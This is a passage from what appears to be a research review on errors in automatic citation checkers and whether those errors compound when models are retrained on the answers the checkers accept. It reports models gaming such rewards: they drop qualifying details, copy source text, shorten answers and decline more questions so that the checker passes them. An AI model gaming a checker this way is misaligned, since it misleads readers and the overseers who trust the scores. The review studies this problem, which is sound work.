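A yes-or-no verdict can't show that a statement is partly supported. The statement that adds "fewer strokes" restates the trial correctly except for its last few words, which lack a source. The checker should fail it, but may not, because accurate text can raise the score of inaccurate text beside it, as the appended source sentences did in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests.

An entailment model can reject correct citations when a sentence combines facts from two passages. Neither passage entails the whole sentence, so a model that reads them one at a time will reject both.

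A common remedy is to split the statement into sub-claims and check each one. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *WebCiteS*, using Chinese summaries of web search results in which human annotators had marked the correct citations. One model split each sentence, typically into about two sub-claims, and an entailment model compared the sentence and its sub-claims with every source. The checker counted a source as a proper citation if it entailed any sub-claim and did not contradict the sentence. With splitting, the checker found 82.3% of the annotators' citations, up from 74.5%. The share of its citations that were correct stayed at 77.7%, so the additional ones were about as accurate as the rest.

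Under Deng and colleagues' rule, a sentence has full support if the cited sources entail either the whole sentence or all of its sub-claims, and none contradicts it. Splitting a sentence into sub-claims can therefore lead the checker to accept a sentence it would have rejected, but not to reject one it has already accepted whole. To catch the added strokes, a training filter would have to require every sub-claim to pass.

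Even that rule would help little with the dropped age limit. The statement splits into a claim about a 12-week trial and a claim that the drug lowered patients' pressure by 4 mmHg, and the checker still has to detect that the second is too broad. A qualification that the writer left out never becomes a sub-claim, so splitting isolates only what the writer added.

The model that splits sentences into sub-claims also makes mistakes. In about 8% of cases, according to the entailment model, the sub-claims left out part of the sentence's content, so an unsupported fact could go unchecked.

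### The checker's own knowledge

A checker with some medical knowledge might accept the added claim about strokes because it is plausible. The evidence for this error comes from general language models, which learned many facts in training.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini with documents that contradicted what it had probably learned. They used factual claims from Wikipedia, each with a source document, and altered versions in which both the claim and the document were false. For each document, the model scored one summary that followed it and one that did not. It gave the unsupported summary the higher score in 0.2% of cases with the genuine documents and 3.1% with the altered ones, where the unsupported summary stated the true fact. The average score gap between supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed with the altered documents.

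An error rate of 3.1% is small, but a ranking test may understate how often a filter would accept unsupported claims, because a checker could rank the two summaries correctly and still score both above the pass mark. The test documents also contradicted the unsupported summary outright, whereas the trial passage doesn't mention strokes, which gives the checker less reason to reject the claim.

Some judges did far worse when they graded answers to questions. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to grade by the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 49 points, depending on the questions and the kind of replacement. The drop was largest when the candidate matched the new reference and the judge should have passed it. Accuracy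 hardly changed when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, which suggests that the drop came from a conflict between the reference and the judge's own knowledge.

Larger models did not reliably lose fewer points. GPT-5, however, never lost more than 3, and a version of the open model Qwen3 that reasons before it answers lost 14 points on science questions, compared with 49 for the ordinary version. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the drop when the false reference was plausible, but increased it from 49 points to 66 on science questions with a randomly chosen reference.

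These judges were not checking citations, and real sources are rarely as strange as the random references, one of which names someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper. Still, the result suggests that a judge relying on what it learned in training may not only pass the strokes in Ramprasad and Wallace's test because they are plausible, but also fail an accurate report of a surprising trial. A loop with such a judge would then train the model on answers that lean towards what the judge had already learned.

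Judges can also rely too much on the information developers give them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell that a newer document had replaced a cited one. In its tests, judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations when they received the texts with an incomplete record of replacements than when they received the texts alone.

### Rejecting sound statements

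Models can also make the opposite error and reject a supported claim because it shares few words with the passage. In the lowest range of overlap, BERT rejected almost half of the hypotheses that the premise entailed, and RoBERTa rejected almost a third. A faithful rewording of the trial might be, "Over twelve weeks, the medicine reduced the upper blood pressure reading of people below 60 by 4 mmHg," which shares a little over a third of its words with the passage. At that level of overlap, BERT wrongly rejected 35% of entailed hypotheses and RoBERTa 21%. The corrections that Rajaee and colleagues tried for the word-overlap bias had no effect on this reverse bias.

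Ramprasad and Wallace found that some automatic checkers changed their scores more after a harmless rewording than after a factual correction. They compared small factual corrections by human editors with paraphrases and simplifications by GPT-4, which were meant to preserve the facts. The question-based method did not respond meaningfully to the corrections. Two of the specialised models often lowered the score when a sentence kept its meaning but gained a negative, for example when "mistakenly believed" became "did not realize". GPT-4o-mini was the only method that consistently told corrections and harmless edits apart. GPT-4 may have occasionally introduced errors, though Ramprasad and Wallace think this was rare.

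Other false rejections happen because the checker does not put the evidence together. Among GPT-3.5's false rejections that involved fine detail, Li and colleagues attributed 46% to the model ignoring or misreading details in the source, and 39% to its failure to make an inference or summary that a person would make easily. Adding the user's question to the input did not help, and sometimes led the model to reject a source that supported the statement but did not answer the question.

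Deng and colleagues' entailment model rejected about 15% of the sentences in the human-edited summaries when it checked them against the annotators' citations. Splitting reduced this to 12%. Some of those citations may have been wrong, but the annotators had checked each one and inspectors had reviewed their work.

False rejections also shape what a model learns. If a checker rejects faithful rewordings and passes close copies, the training data will contain more copying than the model's original answers did. That would fit the increase in copying that Huang, Hu and colleagues noticed in their model after training with TRUE, although they did not test this explanation.

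### How often each error occurs

*AttributionBench* directly tests TRUE, the checker used in START. Li and colleagues included equal numbers of supported and unsupported statements in each set, so doubling their published error shares gives TRUE's error rate for each kind. The table shows these rates for TRUE without further training.

| Set of statements | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
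| ExpertQA, questions from specialists | 36% | 55% |
| Stanford-GenSearch, search engine answers | 32% | 31% |
| HAGRID, information-seeking questions | 29% | 14% |
| AttributedQA, short factual questions | 16% | 14% |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 10% | 17% |
| AttrEval-GenSearch, New Bing answers | 5% | 41% |
| LFQA, long answers to ELI5 questions | 2% | 36% |

On average across the seven sets, TRUE wrongly accepted about 18% of unsupported statements and wrongly rejected about 30% of supported ones. This fits START's human evaluation, in which people found more full support than TRUE did. In some kinds of text, however, TRUE accepted about a third of the unsupported statements.

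The rates vary too much for any of them to serve as an estimate of TRUE's error rate inside START, and doubtful human labels probably inflate them. Training TRUE further on about 13,000 examples from the benchmark reduced both types of error on the Stanford set. On ExpertQA, false rejection fell from 55% to 23%, but false acceptance rose from 36% to 60%.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the judges of 2026 on citation checking in a loop. The researchers gave eight judges 624 pairs of statement and source, all from one long report on 25 subjects, from beekeeping to black holes. They had deliberately added errors to about 60% of the statements, using 19 kinds of edit, including wrong dates, invented details, reversed causes and overgeneralisation. Six language models proposed the correct labels, and a human reviewer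 checked every one.

The judges rejected nearly all of the negations and about 86% of the subtlest edits, which credited the wrong person, played down a fact or mixed true and false elements. They also wrongly rejected between 18.3% and 47.0% of supported statements, depending on the judge. This evidence, which comes from one adversarial document, suggests that recent judges err more by rejecting supported statements than by accepting unsupported ones.

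The document was unusual in that only 18.4% of its pairs, about 115, had factual support, so the false-rejection rates rest on a small sample. With so many unsupported pairs, even a low false-acceptance rate produces many false acceptances. Three of the eight judges passed more pairs than had support, so their false acceptances outnumbered their false rejections. The detection rates may also overstate how well the judges caught the edits. Far more pairs lacked support than the edits can explain, so some of the edited statements had probably lacked it from the start, and a judge could have rejected them for the original fault.

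Verma found the opposite pattern in legal citations. On court opinions, 13 of the 14 configurations accepted wrong pages at a higher rate than they rejected valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6, which was in both tests, rejected at least 18% of the supported statements in Leung and colleagues' report. On the court opinions, it rejected only 4% of the valid citations but accepted 63% of the wrong pages.

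Leung and colleagues' test mostly changed facts in the statement, which often produced a visible mismatch with the source, while Verma's left the statement alone and supplied a different page on the same subject. Most citation systems choose among passages that a search has returned for one question, so the wrong passages they cite will often resemble Verma's pages more than the unrelated distractors in START's training.

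## When does a checker's error grow from round to round?

A checker that overlooks dropped age limits will let some statements with this error into the training data in every round. Their number grows relative to accurate statements only if the checker passes them more often than it passes accurate ones. The arithmetic below shows why, and how fast the mix can change. It uses invented shares and rates because Huang and colleagues did not report how often TRUE passed each kind of statement in START.

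### Three kinds of statement

Divide a model's statements into three classes. Good statements have full support. Blind-spot statements lack it in a way the checker usually misses, like the dropped age limit. Detectably bad statements lack it in a way the checker usually catches. Let $G$, $B$ and $D$ be their shares, which add up to 1, and let $a_G$, $a_B$ and $a_D$ be the fractions of each class that the checker accepts. The overall pass rate is

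$$A = a_G G + a_B B + a_D D$$

Now suppose that retraining reproduces what the checker accepted, so that the new model writes each class in the proportion it had among the accepted statements. The new shares are

$$G' = \frac{a_G}{A}\,G, \qquad B' = \frac{a_B}{A}\,B, \qquad D' = \frac{a_D}{A}\,D$$

Dividing $B'$ by $G'$ removes the pass rate:

$$\frac{B'}{G'} = \frac{a_B}{a_G}\cdot\frac{B}{G}$$

Every round therefore multiplies the ratio of blind-spot to good statements by $a_B/a_G$. The blind spot compounds if this factor is above 1, holds steady if it is 1, and shrinks if it is below 1. The formula for $G'$ also shows that full support, the share of good statements, rises when good statements pass more often than the average statement and falls when they pass less often.

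### A worked example

Suppose 50% of the model's statements are good, 15% fall in the blind spot and 35% are detectably bad. The checker accepts 80% of the good statements, 90% of those in the blind spot and 10% of the detectably bad ones, so the factor is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Good | Blind spot | Detectably bad | Pass rate | Faulty statements that pass |
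|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 57.0 | 34.0 |
| After round 1 | 70.2 | 23.7 | 6.1 | 78.1 | 73.5 |
| After round 2 | 71.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 | 82.2 | 87.8 |
| After round 3 | 70.0 | 29.9 | 0.1 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| After round 10 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 90.0 |

The first round helps a lot because it removes most of the detectably bad statements. Once those are gone, the filter can only favor statements in the checker's blind spot, which pass slightly more often than good ones. The share of statements with full support peaks after the second round, when the overall pass rate has already risen above 80%, the rate for good statements. After ten rounds, the model's statements have full support about as often as before training, but the checker passes 85% of them instead of 57%.

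The last column gives the checker's false acceptance rate over all faulty statements. It rises from 34% to 90% even though the checker never changes, because the faults it can catch disappear and the others remain. A test of the checker on the untrained model's answers would badly understate the later rate.

Measurements across different models show a similar pattern. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o-mini checked solutions to school mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, whose mistakes were subtler. Gupta and Joshi cite another checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Neither comparison follows one model through successive rounds, but both show that a checker's error rate depends on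 the model it checks.

This shift matters for a more reassuring result. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed reinforcement learning with a checker that makes mistakes. They sorted answers into good and bad and described the checker by Youden's index, the acceptance rate for good answers minus the acceptance rate for bad ones:

$$J = a_{\text{good}} - a_{\text{bad}}$$

Bad answers die out if $J$ is positive, take over if it is negative, and show no trend if it is zero. In a test of this, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on Python problems, with the correct verdicts flipped at random. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training and 20.8% after training with correct verdicts. With flipped verdicts, it solved 13.4% when $J$ was zero and almost none when $J$ was −0.1.

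In the worked example, $J$ starts at 0.80 − 0.34 = 0.46. After the second round it is 0.80 − 0.88 = −0.08, and the next round makes the model worse. One class of faults was growing relative to good statements from the start, but the early average doesn't show it. Random flips can't produce this reversal, because they affect all wrong answers alike. Rad and colleagues allow rates to change over time in their theory but kept them fixed in their experiments. According to Gupta and Joshi, developing a theory of errors that a model can learn to exploit is an open problem.

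### Blind spots that hold steady or fade

The outcome depends heavily on $a_B$. The next table changes only that number and gives the percentages of good and blind-spot statements.

| Blind-spot statements accepted | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70.2 / 23.7 | 71.9 / 27.3 | 70.0 / 29.9 | 50.7 / 49.3 |
| 80% | 72.1 / 21.6 | 76.3 / 22.9 | 76.8 / 23.1 | 76.9 / 23.1 |
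| 60% | 76.2 / 17.1 | 84.8 / 14.3 | 88.7 / 11.2 | 98.3 / 1.7 |

If the checker passes 80% of blind-spot statements, the same rate as for good ones, there are still three of them for every ten good statements after each round. If it passes 60%, blind-spot statements almost disappear over time, even though the checker misses most of them.

The blind spot's share rises in the first round in all three cases because detectably bad statements become rarer, which raises the share of everything else. An early rise is therefore poor evidence of compounding. The ratio of blind-spot statements to good ones is more informative, and it changes slowly. If it grows by a factor of 1.125 each round, it doubles about every six rounds. If only 1% of the first model's statements fell in the blind spot, such statements would need about 33 rounds to become as common as good ones. A loop of three rounds, like START's,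 would raise the ratio by 42%.

### Why false rejection matters

The denominator $a_G$ is the share of good statements that the checker accepts. If the checker accepted all of them, $a_G$ would be 1, and the bad statements in a blind spot could not become more common relative to good ones, however many of the bad ones it accepted.

Tests of computer programs come close to this case, since a correct program normally passes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used reinforcement learning to train small models on programming tasks with so few tests that some wrong programs passed. A wrong program that passed once would pass every time, so this was a true blind spot. Over 400 training steps, the share of rewarded programs that failed a much larger set of tests stayed flat for two models and fell for the third. The arithmetic predicts no growth here, because a wrong program that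 always passes has no advantage over a correct one that does too.

Support checkers leave more room for errors to grow. In *AttributionBench*, TRUE wrongly rejected about 30% of supported statements on average, so a fault that it passed more than 70% of the time would become more common relative to good statements. The threshold may be lower for hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of its problems but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. At the 49% rate, any fault that passes more than 51% of the time compounds.

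An experiment by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, seems to contradict this. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on its own solutions to programming problems, always using the same number of accepted solutions. Hiding three quarters of the correct candidates and filling the quota from the rest changed the result by only 0.03 percentage points. Replacing a quarter of the accepted solutions with wrong ones lowered it by 1.58 points.

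Both results fit the formula. Zhou and colleagues hid correct solutions but let no wrong ones in, so $a_B$ and the factor were both zero. False rejection alone doesn't harm the mix, but it increases the effect of any false acceptance. The zero factor in this experiment therefore doesn't carry over to a citation checker that makes both kinds of error.

Training on rejected answers also does more direct harm. Zhou and colleagues also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to one question and makes those with below-average scores less likely. GRPO pushed the model away from correct programs that had been wrongly rejected. START's preference training carries the same risk.

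A checker may also accept some supported statements more often than others. In tests by Rajaee and colleagues, BERT accepted unsupported statements made only of the source's words more often than supported rewordings, but less often than supported copies. With such a checker, shortened copies that drop the age limit would become more common relative to faithful rewordings, but less common relative to faithful copies.

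The good statements in the worked example can be split into rewordings (40% of all statements, accepted 76% of the time) and close copies (10%, accepted 96% of the time), which keeps their average acceptance rate at 80%. The blind spot then grows to 36% after ten rounds, instead of 49%, before declining to 28% after 20 rounds. By then, close copies make up 69% of all statements and rewordings only 3%. In the long run, the class with the highest acceptance rate dominates, and it may consist of accurate but heavily copied sentences.

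### When every statement must pass

START's rule that every statement in an answer must pass can greatly strengthen a small advantage.

Take answers of five statements and suppose that each answer is wholly of one kind. If the checker judges each statement independently, an answer made of good statements passes with probability $0.80^5$, or 33%, and one made of blind-spot statements passes with probability $0.90^5$, or 59%. The factor per round becomes

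$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.80}\right)^5 \approx 1.80$$

One round now shifts the ratio as far as five rounds did before. With the worked example's starting shares, the share of good answers rises from 50% to 65%, then falls to 51% and then 36%, so the decline that took ten rounds now takes two.

Real answers mix the classes. An answer with four good statements and one dropped age limit is only 1.125 times as likely to pass as one with five good statements. If the classes were scattered at random, so that one faulty statement in an answer made another no more likely, the factor for statements would also go back to 1.125. The other four statements would be equally likely to pass whether the fifth was good or not, so the stricter rule would give neither class an extra advantage.

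The true factor lies between these values and depends on how strongly faults of one kind cluster. Some clustering is likely, because a source full of conditions offers many chances to drop one, and a model that tends to simplify will do so repeatedly. Over three rounds, the ratio would grow by 42% with no clustering and almost sixfold with complete clustering. The gap is wider for long answers, with a factor of 3.2 per round when there are ten statements of one kind.

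### When almost everything passes

A filter can change the mix of answers only by rejecting some of them. In START's third round, 95.9% of answers passed. If 70% of the answers were good and every rejected answer was a good one, 94% of the good answers would still have passed. The ratio of blind-spot to good answers could then have risen by at most about 6% in that round.

This pass rate also shows that the worked example's fixed rates don't describe START. In the example, even answers made entirely of blind-spot statements pass only 59% of the time. START's acceptance rates must have risen during training. A fixed entailment model always gives the same verdict on the same text, so an acceptance rate of 80% means that it accepts 80% of the wordings the language model uses. Training on those wordings makes them more common, which could explain the rise. As $a_G$ approaches 1, false rejections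 disappear and blind-spot statements lose their advantage, although they keep whatever share they have already gained.

Egashira and colleagues produced an extreme form of this saturation with reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems. Their checker wrongly accepted answers that were close to the correct value. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost every answer earned the same reward. Methods that compare answers to the same question give the model nothing to learn from when all the answers get the same score, and the model stalled below the level it reached with a perfect checker.

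However, slowing gains don't prove that a checker has a blind spot. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained a model on its own checked solutions and measured how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded. On easy problems, the gain was 7.2 points in one round and 1.9 in the next, and on hard problems it was 5.1 and then 2.8. Gains slowed in all four independent training runs, although Zhou and colleagues describe the checkers in this line of work as exact.

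Once nearly every answer passes, START's ranking determines which ones the model learns from, and it favours answers that cover more of the warm-up claims. Suppose one such claim is that the drug lowers systolic pressure. TRUE may rate this claim as more clearly entailed by a statement without the age limit than by one that restricts the effect to patients under 60. The ranking would then favour the statement without the limit, even if both statements always passed the filter. Preference training could add to this, because in some of START's pairs the preferred answer is also the more complete of two that pass. Huang and colleagues did not test for this effect, and START's invented documents probably contain few such limits.

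### What retraining really reproduces

The recursion assumes that a model copies the mix of its training data exactly, but real training falls far short of that. Zhou and colleagues' model solved 20.4% of new problems at first. Training on accepted solutions that were all correct raised this by 7.4 points to 27.8%, whereas exact copying would have raised it to 100%. The gain was roughly proportional to the share of correct solutions in the training data, at 3.6 points when half were correct and 1.9 when a quarter were.

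If the model only partly imitates the accepted answers, its mix of answers shifts more slowly but in the same direction. When it moves only halfway from its old mix to the accepted one, the ratio in the worked example rises by 6 or 7% per round instead of 12.5%. Some faults may also spread faster than others. Leaving out a condition is a simple habit of wording, which a model might learn more easily than how to write correct programs.

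The choice of questions also affects whether the error grows. START reuses its questions and documents, so it gradually runs out of faults that the filter can detect. New questions would bring back some detectable faults for the filter to catch, but their sources could also contain more conditions, and so create more chances for errors in the checker's blind spot.

Sampling many answers per question can increase contamination in another way. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. If a model answers correctly with probability $\alpha$, and the checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction $\epsilon$ of wrong ones, this probability is

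$$\Psi(\alpha) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\epsilon}$$

When $\epsilon$ is 10%, about 9% of accepted answers are wrong for a question the model gets right half the time, compared with 91% for a question it gets right 1% of the time. If developers draw only one answer to the harder question, the checker usually rejects it and there is nothing to train on, but if they draw 16, the checker accepts at least one 84% of the time.

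Suppose half the questions are of each type, and the loop keeps one accepted answer per question, chosen at random. Going from one sample per question to 16 raises the share of wrong answers in the training data from 23% to 46%, with the same model and checker. START also keeps one answer per question, so its hardest questions could contribute more faults than you would expect from their pass rates.

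A loop can also avoid training on accepted answers. Rajput and colleagues studied one that trains only on a stronger model's corrections of rejected answers. Training then neither corrects nor reinforces errors in the checker's blind spot. In theory, the rate of errors reaching users levels off at or below the initial error rate times the initial false acceptance rate. In the worked example, that limit would be 0.50 × 0.34, or 17%. Rajput and colleagues could not confirm the limit with real language models because their models got worse under this training.

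### Score advantages that add up

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, put this kind of feedback into a more general theory. They studied systems that generate candidates, check them, store those that pass and retrain on the store. Their theory gives each possible output $x$ a score $s_t(x)$ that depends on what the system has accepted so far. The next model's distribution $Q_{t+1}$ is the $Q$ that maximises

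$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_Q[s_t(x)] - D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q_t) - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q_{\text{base}})$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The expression rewards high scores but penalises moving away from the current model $Q_t$ and from a fixed base distribution $Q_{\text{base}}$, such as the original model. The constant $\eta$ sets how strongly the scores count, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $Q_{\text{base}}$.

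Without an anchor, $\lambda$ is zero. Let $R_t$ be how many times more likely the model is to produce $x$ than another output $y$. The next round changes this ratio to

$$R_{t+1} = R_t\,e^{\eta\,(s_t(x)-s_t(y))}$$

Each round multiplies the ratio, so score advantages add up in its logarithm, the log-odds. The three-class recursion is the special case where $\eta s_t$ is the logarithm of a class's acceptance rate. In the worked example, each round adds log 1.125, about 0.12, to the log-odds of blind-spot over good statements.

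The theorem on retraining covers both cases. If an accepted output keeps a score advantage of at least $\Delta$ over a valid alternative that the system has not yet found, the alternative's relative probability falls at least as fast as $e^{-\eta\Delta t}$. The alternative can become so unlikely that the system may never produce it, even though it was possible at the start. In a citation loop, an early habit of dropping conditions could likewise make more careful wordings very unlikely.

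With an anchor, the distortion has a limit. At every round,

$$e^{-C}Q_{\text{base}}(x) \le Q_t(x) \le e^{C}Q_{\text{base}}(x), \qquad C = \max\left\{C_0,\ \frac{\eta L}{\lambda}\right\}$$

Here $L$ is the largest possible gap between two scores, and $C_0$ measures how far the first model was from the base. The anchor shrinks old advantages in every round, so they can't grow without limit.

If the scores are constant and the first model equals the base, the mix settles where an unanchored loop would be after $1/\lambda$ rounds. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the worked example would settle at the mix of round 2, with 71.9% good statements. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, it would continue to the mix of round 10. But a very strong anchor also preserves the detectably bad statements, which would stay at 6.1% with $\lambda$ at 1.

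START has no comparable anchor in its preference training. Huang and colleagues take DPO's frozen reference copy from the model they have just fine-tuned on accepted answers. This copy limits how much the model changes within a round, as the penalty for leaving $Q_t$ does, but each round uses a new copy.

Avestimehr and colleagues call their framework stylised. It describes how probabilities shift but doesn't model how a neural network learns, so it can't give a growth rate for a real system. Their anchor limits how strongly false acceptances can shape later answers, but doesn't remove them.

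They derive a separate "contamination trap" for systems that search for new knowledge. Suppose the model produces a valid new discovery with probability $M$ and something invalid with probability $U$, and the checker accepts these at rates $r$ and $\delta$, respectively. When discoveries are rare, the ratio of invalid additions to new valid ones is about $\delta U/(rM)$. As the easy discoveries run out, $M$ falls and the ratio rises, even if the checker's accuracy doesn't change. With $\delta$ at 5%, $U$ at 30% and $r$ at 90%, invalid items make up about 5% of the additions when $M$ is 30%, but 63% when it is 1%.

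This result applies only loosely to citation, because it counts a valid item once but an invalid one every time the checker accepts it. In a citation loop, an accurate statement about the drug trial need not be discarded for resembling an earlier one, because it is still useful for training. The trap would matter if developers removed repeated answers or kept only those that added new claims. New accurate statements could then become scarce while unsupported ones continued to pass.

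## Has such growth been measured in trained models?

No published study of a citation loop appears to have measured such growth. Measuring it would require people or a stronger panel to judge, after every round, whether the sources support the claims, so that their judgements could be compared with the checker's. Huang and colleagues collected human judgements for START only after the third round. The clearest measurements come from reinforcement learning on other tasks, where researchers have compared the judge used in training with better judges as the model changed.

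### Citation loops with a second checker

A loop that filters with one checker and grades with another gives at least a partial view of such growth. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (Aly, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a loop, called CaLF. It starts from four examples of well-cited answers. In each round, the model uses real retrieved passages to answer questions, a small checker called AlignScore filters the answers, and the model trains on those that pass. The loop ends when the pass rate stops rising. TRUE, a checker with a different design and different training data, grades the results.

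On ASQA, citation F1 rose mostly in the first three rounds, then levelled off without falling. The model also gave more of the expected answers with support from its passages. If it had been learning to exploit weaknesses peculiar to AlignScore, TRUE's score should eventually have dropped. This is only mild evidence against fast drift, because both checkers may miss the same faults, such as a claim that leaves out an age limit given in its source.

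People graded only the finished model. They scored its citation F1 at 91.5%, compared with 72.7% for the same model trained on the four examples alone, so the loop improved the citations.

Aly and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the loop with four different checkers as the filter. TRUE graded every run.

| Filter | Filter's score on a separate benchmark | Citation F1 on ASQA |
|---|---|---|
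| DeBERTa model | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| TRUE | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| Newer T5 model | 87.8 | 77.7 |

Better filters generally led to better citations, but TRUE came third on the benchmark and first in citation F1. The results for filters with similar benchmark scores suggest that TRUE's citation F1 should have been about 73, so using the same checker for filtering and grading probably added around eight points. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the standard deviation between repeated runs in the main ASQA experiments was at most 2.5 points.

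A3 showed no such advantage after a single filter. Repeated filtering of a model's own answers could explain the difference by fitting the model to its checker, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The CaLF figures also don't show whether the advantage grew over several rounds or appeared in full in the first.

*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler cross-check. An entailment model chose the citations in the training data, and GPT-3.5-turbo later regraded the results. The two models' grading standards were very different, but the same systems came out better at citing under both. This is evidence that citation really improved, but it doesn't show how much of the score was inflated.

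### Models rewarded for supported sentences

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models on a reward close to START's attributability score, which is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker marks as supported by the passages. The table gives their ASQA results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. It compares GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

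| Training | Supported sentences, by the checker | Copied words | Words per answer | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 27.6% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 41.8% |
| DPO, pairs with similar copying | 90.4% | 44.9% | 60 | 43.8% |

GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers became short extracts that left out much of what the question asked for. The checker was correct here, because copied sentences are better supported. In a separate dataset with human labels, the sources failed to support 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves and 1.9% of those they copied. By the earlier arithmetic, training also shifts answers toward copying when close copies pass more often than faithful rewordings. This shift makes answers worse for readers without necessarily increasing false acceptances.

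Copying rose somewhat even when the two answers in each DPO pair contained similar amounts of copied text. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports a related shortcut in another model, which was rewarded only for grounded facts. That model's answers became much shorter within a few updates, because saying less is the safest way to avoid unsupported sentences.

Pham and colleagues checked for real improvement with a judge that took no part in training. In these runs, they used GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Of the sentences Llama-3.1-8B wrote itself, the share the judge marked as unsupported fell from 17.9% to 12.5%, averaged over five datasets. Answers stayed about as long and copying rose by only three percentage points, so this looks like a real gain from an imperfect checker. The results for the two Qwen models are less convincing, because those models also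 learned to decline 23% and 44% of questions, up from about 5%.

The early system GopherCite learned from human preferences, so it is weak evidence about a fixed entailment checker. A closer precedent is a summarisation study by Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, which rewarded a model when its one-sentence summary of a BBC article followed from the article. Their entailment model came from the researchers behind TRUE and also had 11 billion parameters. A penalty kept the summariser near its starting point.

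Three people judged each of 100 summaries from every version. They had to reject a summary for any slight departure from the article.

| Version | Accepted by the checker | Accepted by people | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 27.3% | 22 |
| Trained once on filtered summaries | 74.5% | 31.3% | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 18 |

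People found support twice as often after training, which is a large real gain. The checker's acceptance rate was 37 percentage points above the human rate before training and 38 points above it after, so the overall gap hardly changed.

The summaries that remained faulty, however, had become much harder for the checker to catch. Before training, people rejected 73% of summaries and the checker rejected 36%, so the checker must have accepted at least half of the faulty ones. After training with the weaker penalty, people rejected 43% and the checker rejected 5%, so it must have accepted at least 88% of the faulty ones. The rate before training could have been that high only if the checker had rejected every summary that people accepted. These bounds are rough because the human figures are based on 100 summaries, but they fit the worked example, where the false acceptance rate rises even though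 the checker never changes.

Most of the remaining faults also look like the added claim about strokes in the drug example. A majority of raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the version with the weaker penalty, and 28 of those contained a local invention, usually a name, number, place or role that the article did not mention. One summary correctly called a man an ambassador, but the article did not give his post. The checker had accepted most of these summaries.

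Roit and colleagues then looked at 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, usually from fail to pass. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. Such omissions are often harmless in a news summary and can remove an error, but omitting an age limit makes a claim too broad. This is evidence that an entailment reward encourages models to omit details, and a reason to worry about which ones they omit, but Roit and colleagues did not count how often the omissions were misleading.

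Copying rose only slightly in the 11-billion-parameter model. The smallest model they tried, with 220 million parameters, halved the length of its summaries instead.

### Invented citations and post-training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked whether ordinary post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, pushes models to invent references. Reward hacking here means scoring well on a stand-in for quality while actual quality gets worse. The study tested three series of open models at four stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final release. Each model answered 900 questions on US law, science and medicine from memory. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis before collecting answers.

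Asking post-trained models for at least two citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length explains just part of the effect. In the original base models, which seldom cited anything, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to 1%. In a fourth base model, added later, the share rose from 48% to 72%.

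To test for reward hacking, Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would grow fastest from stage to stage on questions whose real sources are obscure, where reward hacking should most encourage inventing one. The prediction failed in both the original 12 models and an enlarged set of 15. Most of the overall rise had also appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began, which makes a preference reward less likely to be the main cause.

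The study never changed a training reward, and Naboulsi accepts that plain instruction-following could produce the same results. It measured whether the cited works exist. It had a category for real works cited for the wrong claim, but the grading found none, so the study can't show whether the cited works supported the claims less well over time. The study is weak evidence either way about a loop like START, where the model cites from a list of passages.

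### A fixed judge against a stronger panel

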